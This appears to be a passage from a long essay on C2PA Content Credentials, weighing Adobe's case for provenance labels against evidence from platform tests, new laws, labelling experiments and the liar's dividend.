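The dial is also the wrong measure for some purposes, because it falls as a photographer uses more AI, and a picture can mislead without any AI. A photographer can crop out the police line or present a photo of last year's flood as this week's. The second trick works unless viewers check the date.

### Two classes of camera

Patel thought the dial would favour people with expensive equipment. He pointed out that Leicas cost a lot and that the Sony cameras with Content Credentials were basically for news agencies, while social justice movements around the world had relied on smartphones. He worried about creating one class of cameras that people trust and another that they don't.

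"We're class-free here at Adobe," Rao replied. He saw no reason any phone should lack the technology, and said the chip maker Qualcomm had promised to support it in its Snapdragon chips.

He was right about the technology. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google builds signing into the Pixel 10 Pro, an expensive but otherwise ordinary phone. Nikon's trouble with the Z6 III shows that a professional camera isn't necessarily more trustworthy than a phone.

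But there are reasons for Patel's worry besides price. Someone filming the police may not want a time, a place and a name attached to the file. The specification encourages makers to let users leave such details out, but on Rao's dial, users who do so can ask for less trust. Older phones will also keep taking unsigned pictures for years. A missing record means nothing while signed pictures are so rare, but if they become common, people may start to distrust a true picture from a cheap phone because it has no record.

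### What happens on the platforms

Patel returned to labelling in February 2026 in the Decoder episode *Reality is losing the deepfake war*. He and Jess Weatherbed, who covers creative tools for The Verge, discussed the limitations of the C2PA standard during what he called "a full-on reality crisis". An earlier Verge article listed with the episode had a headline about why nobody was using a system that can sort real pictures from fakes.

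Content Credentials are lost largely on social media platforms. In July 2023 Rao told the Senate subcommittee that the label "travels with the content wherever it goes". But in the same testimony he asked Congress to make platforms keep creators' attributions, so he evidently knew that platforms might remove them.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether social platforms keep Content Credentials. The video was made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and carried credentials that identified it as AI-made. None of the eight platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube showed any notice, and viewers had to click into the video's description to find it. Google and Meta, which own several of the platforms, sit on the C2PA's steering committee.

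The online publication Indicator ran a larger test in autumn 2025 that checked only whether platforms displayed a label. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

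These results are partly due to incompatible formats. IPTC explained after the second test that Meta's generator marks its pictures with a plain metadata tag, while OpenAI and Google use a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read only the tag and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest read both, but could not handle Google's more complex manifests. An engineer could fix much of this fairly quickly, and IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms could implement the standard "tomorrow" if they chose to.

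All three tests used AI-made files, whereas Rao mainly wanted to protect real photographs. The Post's result still matters for that goal, because a platform that discards all of an upload's metadata will also discard a camera's signature. A platform that just fails to show an "AI" label may still have kept the record.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. He expected more of them to display it in the coming months, and the second test partly confirmed this. The C2PA's chair, Andrew Jenks, told the Post that users must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry had to keep "evolving our approaches".

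Membership in C2PA is poor evidence that a platform keeps Content Credentials, given how Google's and Meta's platforms did in the Post's test. The coalition prefers to emphasize its growth. In early 2026 it counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials, and in July TikTok joined its steering committee, as C2PA (2026) announced.

People can also check a file themselves. According to the European Broadcasting Union's guide to detection tools, anyone can give a picture to Google's Gemini, which looks for Google's own watermark and can now read Content Credentials too. OpenAI released a similar checker in 2026. These tools help only if the manifest or watermark has survived.

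### What the law requires

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its second test showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Legislators in several places have begun to replace those commitments with legal requirements.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect, and companies that use AI to produce deepfakes to disclose it. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. These rules would do little for Rao's photographer, because they don't require cameras to sign real pictures or platforms to keep the signatures.

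California goes further. Its original act requires the makers of large AI generators to put a hidden disclosure in their output and offer a free tool for detecting it. An amendment that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to look for provenance data that follows a widely used standard, tell users when it shows that a picture came from AI or from a camera, and let them inspect the data. Makers of cameras and phones must offer a way to record provenance on devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028, which is close to what Rao told Patel he wanted. The amendment also bars platforms from knowingly stripping the data, but only where keeping it is technically feasible, and platforms may dispute whether that is the case when they compress uploads.

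## Whether viewers would look at a label and believe it

Laws like California's can require companies to show viewers a picture's record, but can't make anyone read it. Patel and Narayen argued about this in Narayen's Decoder interview. Patel asked whether, in an election year, there was any capability Adobe would refuse to give its AI tools. Narayen talked about Content Credentials instead. He said the infrastructure existed, and the unsolved part was getting people not to trust a picture or video until they had seen its credential. He compared credentials to nutrition labels, and admitted that not everybody reads those before eating.

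Patel told Narayen this sounded "a little bit naive". A fake picture of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with a beard had recently gone viral. Patel said nobody would ask where its nutrition label was. People would think it was a cool picture, and Zuckerberg would play along by posting a picture of his razor. That case was innocent, but Patel didn't think "extremely polarized voters in a superheated election cycle" would look at labels either. He asked whether Narayen was saying this because it was convenient or because he hoped it would come true.

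Narayen answered that it doesn't matter whether people check a joke, and he cited HTTPS, which indicates that the connection to a website is encrypted, as a precedent for checking what does matter. He said people wanted to see it when they began to do business online. But he conceded that he didn't know when consumers would care or how many of them would. He said "there is a missing step in all of this" and that Adobe was open to ideas. Patel then asked again about red lines, and Narayen mentioned counterfeit money and pornography.

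"Naive" is a little harsh, since Narayen had called the problem unsolved before Patel objected. But when Patel asked what Adobe would refuse to do, Narayen described something voters would have to do.

### Rao wanted less

Rao also used the nutrition label comparison, but in his own interview he described a narrower use for the labels. He wanted them for people who need to be believed. A reader who opened the record would see that the photographer "went through the bother of proving what happened". This use didn't require viewers to distrust every picture without a record. Narayen sometimes made a similar point. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade publication, quoted him in May 2024 as saying that "the good guys" would want to add credentials, though he also wanted to train consumers to beware.

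Patel's objection is very strong against Narayen's aim, which depends on the habits of people who aren't looking for proof, but it is weaker against Rao's. A photographer accused of faking a picture can point to the record, which helps her even if only an editor or one honest doubter checks it.

But Rao also wanted to reduce doubt itself. He said people who can't agree on what happened can't argue usefully about policy, and that this was already visible in the Israel-Hamas war. Credentials can reduce that doubt only if the doubters see the record and accept it, and the polarised voters Patel mentioned might do neither.

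### What happened with HTTPS and food labels

The history of HTTPS doesn't support Narayen's account very well. In a 2007 experiment, Stuart Schechter and colleagues removed the HTTPS indicators from a bank's website and asked people to log in. The missing indicators led no one to withhold their password. Google reported that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood precisely what the padlock that browsers used to mark HTTPS meant. Many people take it as a sign that a site is trustworthy, but nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS. In 2023 Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral icon.

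HTTPS spread anyway, largely because a few organisations made it the easy choice for websites. In 2014, Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. Soon afterwards, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, started giving away the necessary certificates. In 2018, after much of the web had switched, Chrome began marking every site without HTTPS as "Not secure". Shoppers may have wanted safe payments, as Narayen said, but they didn't have to learn to inspect anything.

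A Content Credential doesn't help viewers who ignore it unless a platform or an editor acts on it for them, whereas a browser using HTTPS encrypts a customer's card number even if she never looks for the padlock.

Food labels have had some effect on shoppers. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found that labelling cut energy intake by about 7% and fat intake by about 11%. A 2025 Cochrane review of calorie labels found that people chose only about 2% fewer calories. The largest change in the 2019 analysis was in manufacturers' recipes. Labelling was associated with a 64% fall in trans fat, although only a few studies measured this, and a 9% fall in salt.

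Labels can influence producers even when most customers ignore them. A newspaper might take more care with its pictures if anyone could inspect their histories. But a forger can leave the credential off, whereas food companies are legally required to list their ingredients.

### When a missing label means something

Under Narayen's rule, a missing credential is a reason to distrust a picture. That reason is stronger when more genuine pictures have credentials. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures are fake, and that only genuine pictures have credentials. If 5% of the 900 genuine pictures have them, 45 pictures have credentials and 955 don't. All 100 fakes are among the 955, so a picture without credentials is fake about 10.5% of the time, compared with 10% if no pictures had credentials.

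| Genuine pictures with credentials | Genuine pictures without | Chance that an unlabelled picture is fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 855 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 69% |

If 5% of genuine pictures carry credentials, a viewer who follows Narayen's rule rejects 855 genuine pictures to avoid 100 fakes. An unlabelled picture is more likely to be fake than genuine only once about 89% of genuine pictures carry credentials, so the rule works only if almost everyone uses them.

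Actual use is far lower, with manifests on about 0.2% of the images the IPTC checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA manifest as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent", which is the right way to treat it when so few images have one. Even at 95%, the rule would be unfair to the people behind the remaining 45 genuine pictures.

Rao's aim doesn't depend on this kind of coverage. In the example, a labelled picture is always genuine, whether 5% or 95% of genuine pictures have labels. The Nikon that signed an AI image showed that real credentials are less reliable, but a sound credential can help its owner even if hardly anyone else uses credentials.

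### What people do with labels in experiments

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed. Each person rated nine images and videos, then rated them again with C2PA-style provenance records they could open. Two of the researchers, including Andy Parsons, worked at Adobe.

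The records mostly lowered trust in deceptive pictures, especially composites, where people could see the original images. This is good evidence for Rao's slider between the published picture and the original. But some records showed that a picture's history was incomplete or invalid, which lowered trust even when the picture wasn't deceptive. People confused the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture. A photographer whose newspaper breaks her credentials by resizing the file could therefore be believed less than if she had never signed it.

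The experiment provides little evidence about whether people would open a record on their own, because the survey scrolled to each post and had participants answer questions about it, so they were already paying attention. Everyone also rated the feed without records first, so some of the change could have come from rating the same pictures twice. The researchers tried several icons and names, including "Content Credentials", and found no significant differences between them. Participants asked for quicker ways to judge a picture at a glance.

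An "AI-Generated" label on the picture itself is about as quick to read as a label can be. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person saw 24 mock social media posts and judged whether their claims were true. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made true claims. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image correctly labelled, and a third saw some images mislabelled.

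The labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have assumed that labeled posts were false and unlabeled ones were true.

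The participants knew their task was to spot false claims, so casual readers might notice the labels less. About 76% of those who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms. People's support for labels is therefore a poor guide to how much the labels help them.

Other research also supports both side effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on text with a representative sample of British adults, who thought an article was less accurate when it carried an AI label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier work on the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some posts make posts without them seem more credible. The effect persists even when researchers explain how the labels work.

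Narayen wants people to be suspicious of unlabelled pictures, and Adobe promotes Content Credentials for labelling both AI and non-AI pictures. But if platforms mainly label AI pictures, their users may learn to be less suspicious of unlabelled ones.

People can learn to check more carefully if they have a reason to. In an experiment described in *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), researchers promised some participants a badge for judging news posts correctly and others a badge for using reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture. The incentives improved both judgment and checking. Such rewards might be part of Narayen's missing step, but a platform would have to offer them, and a badge may not mean much to a voter who wants the picture to be true.

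### Calling a real picture fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named Rao's worry about doubt the "liar's dividend", meaning the benefit a dishonest person gets from being able to say that true evidence is fake. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, described it in WBUR's *Can we even trust videos anymore?* in December 2025, saying that people were already dismissing real footage from Australia that weekend as fake because it didn't fit their narrative.

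Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people reports of real political scandals, and told some of them that the politician had called the story misinformation. This false denial won the politician more support than saying nothing or apologising when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen a video.

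That is mildly reassuring, but the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video from a text prompt. The denial may well work better against video now. The experiments also didn't test whether a signed record would weaken the denial.

Other evidence supports Rao's worry about doubt. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a review of 67 papers which found that people are more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. Their own participants leaned the same way. Much as Rao proposed, they recommend certifying authentic material as well as labelling AI images. Their example is YouTube, which can tell viewers that a video was "captured with a camera".

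### Patel's view in 2026

By February 2026 Patel had become more pessimistic. He introduced The Verge's *Reality is losing the deepfake war* by saying that the idea of using labels to create a shared reality "might simply never work". He had objected to Narayen that voters wouldn't look at labels, and he now also doubted that the platforms wanted to show them.

He was responding partly to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who had posted a 20-slide essay on New Year's Eve. Mosseri wrote that people would have to move from assuming that what they see is real to "starting with skepticism". According to TechSpot, he told them to pay attention to who is sharing something and why, and warned that this would be uncomfortable because "we're genetically predisposed to believing our eyes".

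Mosseri's advice resembles Narayen's rule, except that viewers would rely on the person who shares the picture instead of the credential. Patel objected that creators are fooled by AI all the time, so trusting them only moves the problem. He also noted that after immigration agents killed Alex Pretti in January 2026, people could say "we all saw it" because there were videos from several angles. If everyone starts with scepticism, he argued, videos like those will carry less weight. Rao had feared this kind of doubt, and Mosseri, the head of a huge photo-sharing platform, was now recommending it as a habit.

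Mosseri also thought it would be more practical to identify real pictures than fake ones. Weatherbed replied that C2PA was supposed to do that, but she thought it had failed as a general safeguard against AI.

In 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on Instagram pictures when their metadata indicated that someone had used an AI tool. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor edits, and Meta soon changed it to "AI info". The metadata may have been accurate, since ordinary editing tools now use AI, but the label suggested that AI had made the whole picture. Rao had wanted viewers to see each edit and judge for themselves, but a three-word label is too short to list the edits.

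Patel said even accurate labels make people angry. Creators think the label devalues their work, and audiences shout at the creators. Weatherbed thought audiences were reacting to a shortcut. She asked why she would want to buy a luxury handbag if the company won't pay creative people to make its advertisement.

This gives the platforms a reason not to label much. Patel argued that Google and Meta, which run some of the largest platforms, can't easily make AI "seem bad" while spending so much on it. He noted that YouTube plans to let creators use AI versions of themselves in sponsored segments, and suspected that it would never label them. Still, most platforms did better in Indicator's second test than in its first, so the incentive is real but not decisive.

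Patel's hardest case was the White House, which had shared AI-altered pictures of people being arrested. He said nobody should be angry at a platform for labelling those pictures, yet the platforms seemed to be doing nothing. A credential wouldn't force platforms to act, and people who support the government might not care about it.

### People whose job is to look

The best reply to Patel is that the public may not need to look at the labels. A picture editor, a fact-checker or a judge has the time and a reason to open a record. World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, says people can already use C2PA to trace edits to photographs and manage pictures on their way to publication. The editor checks the photographer's record, and readers trust the newspaper much as they did before.

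Patel raised a similar idea with Weatherbed in February 2026. Photo agencies' contracts already forbid photographers to alter images, he said, so an agency could add the credentials itself and vouch for pictures from older cameras. Weatherbed said this would probably be the best approach available, but that nobody had set it up.

Microsoft, which helped found the C2PA, has moved some way towards this division of labour. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), including the C2PA's chair, Andrew Jenks, recommend that checking tools consider showing the public only high-confidence results. Forensic investigators could also have access to weaker signals. The researchers worry about "reversal" attacks, which make a real picture look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. For example, someone could make a trivial AI edit to a genuine protest photograph so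 that platforms label it as AI. A casual viewer would see only the label, but an investigator could see that the edit had changed a patch of sky.

Experts can also cope better with what a credential doesn't establish. Young and colleagues point out that trust in a picture depends on trust in whoever signed its record. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that some promoters of C2PA have overstated what it does, so the public and policymakers may trust it too much. A fact-checker can treat a valid signature as one piece of evidence and still call the photographer.

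Courts could use the same kind of evidence when a defendant claims that a genuine recording is a deepfake. Farid told WBUR that courts already have to work out how to handle images, body-camera footage and security video. A reliable record would give both sides something specific to test. For now, though, the security problems that Golaszewski and colleagues found affect experts too.

Relying on experts also wouldn't persuade Patel's polarised voters, since someone who thinks The Wall Street Journal lies is unlikely to change his mind because its picture desk checked a signature. But the Journal's editors would be less likely to publish a fake by mistake, and they would have a better answer when a politician called a real picture fake.
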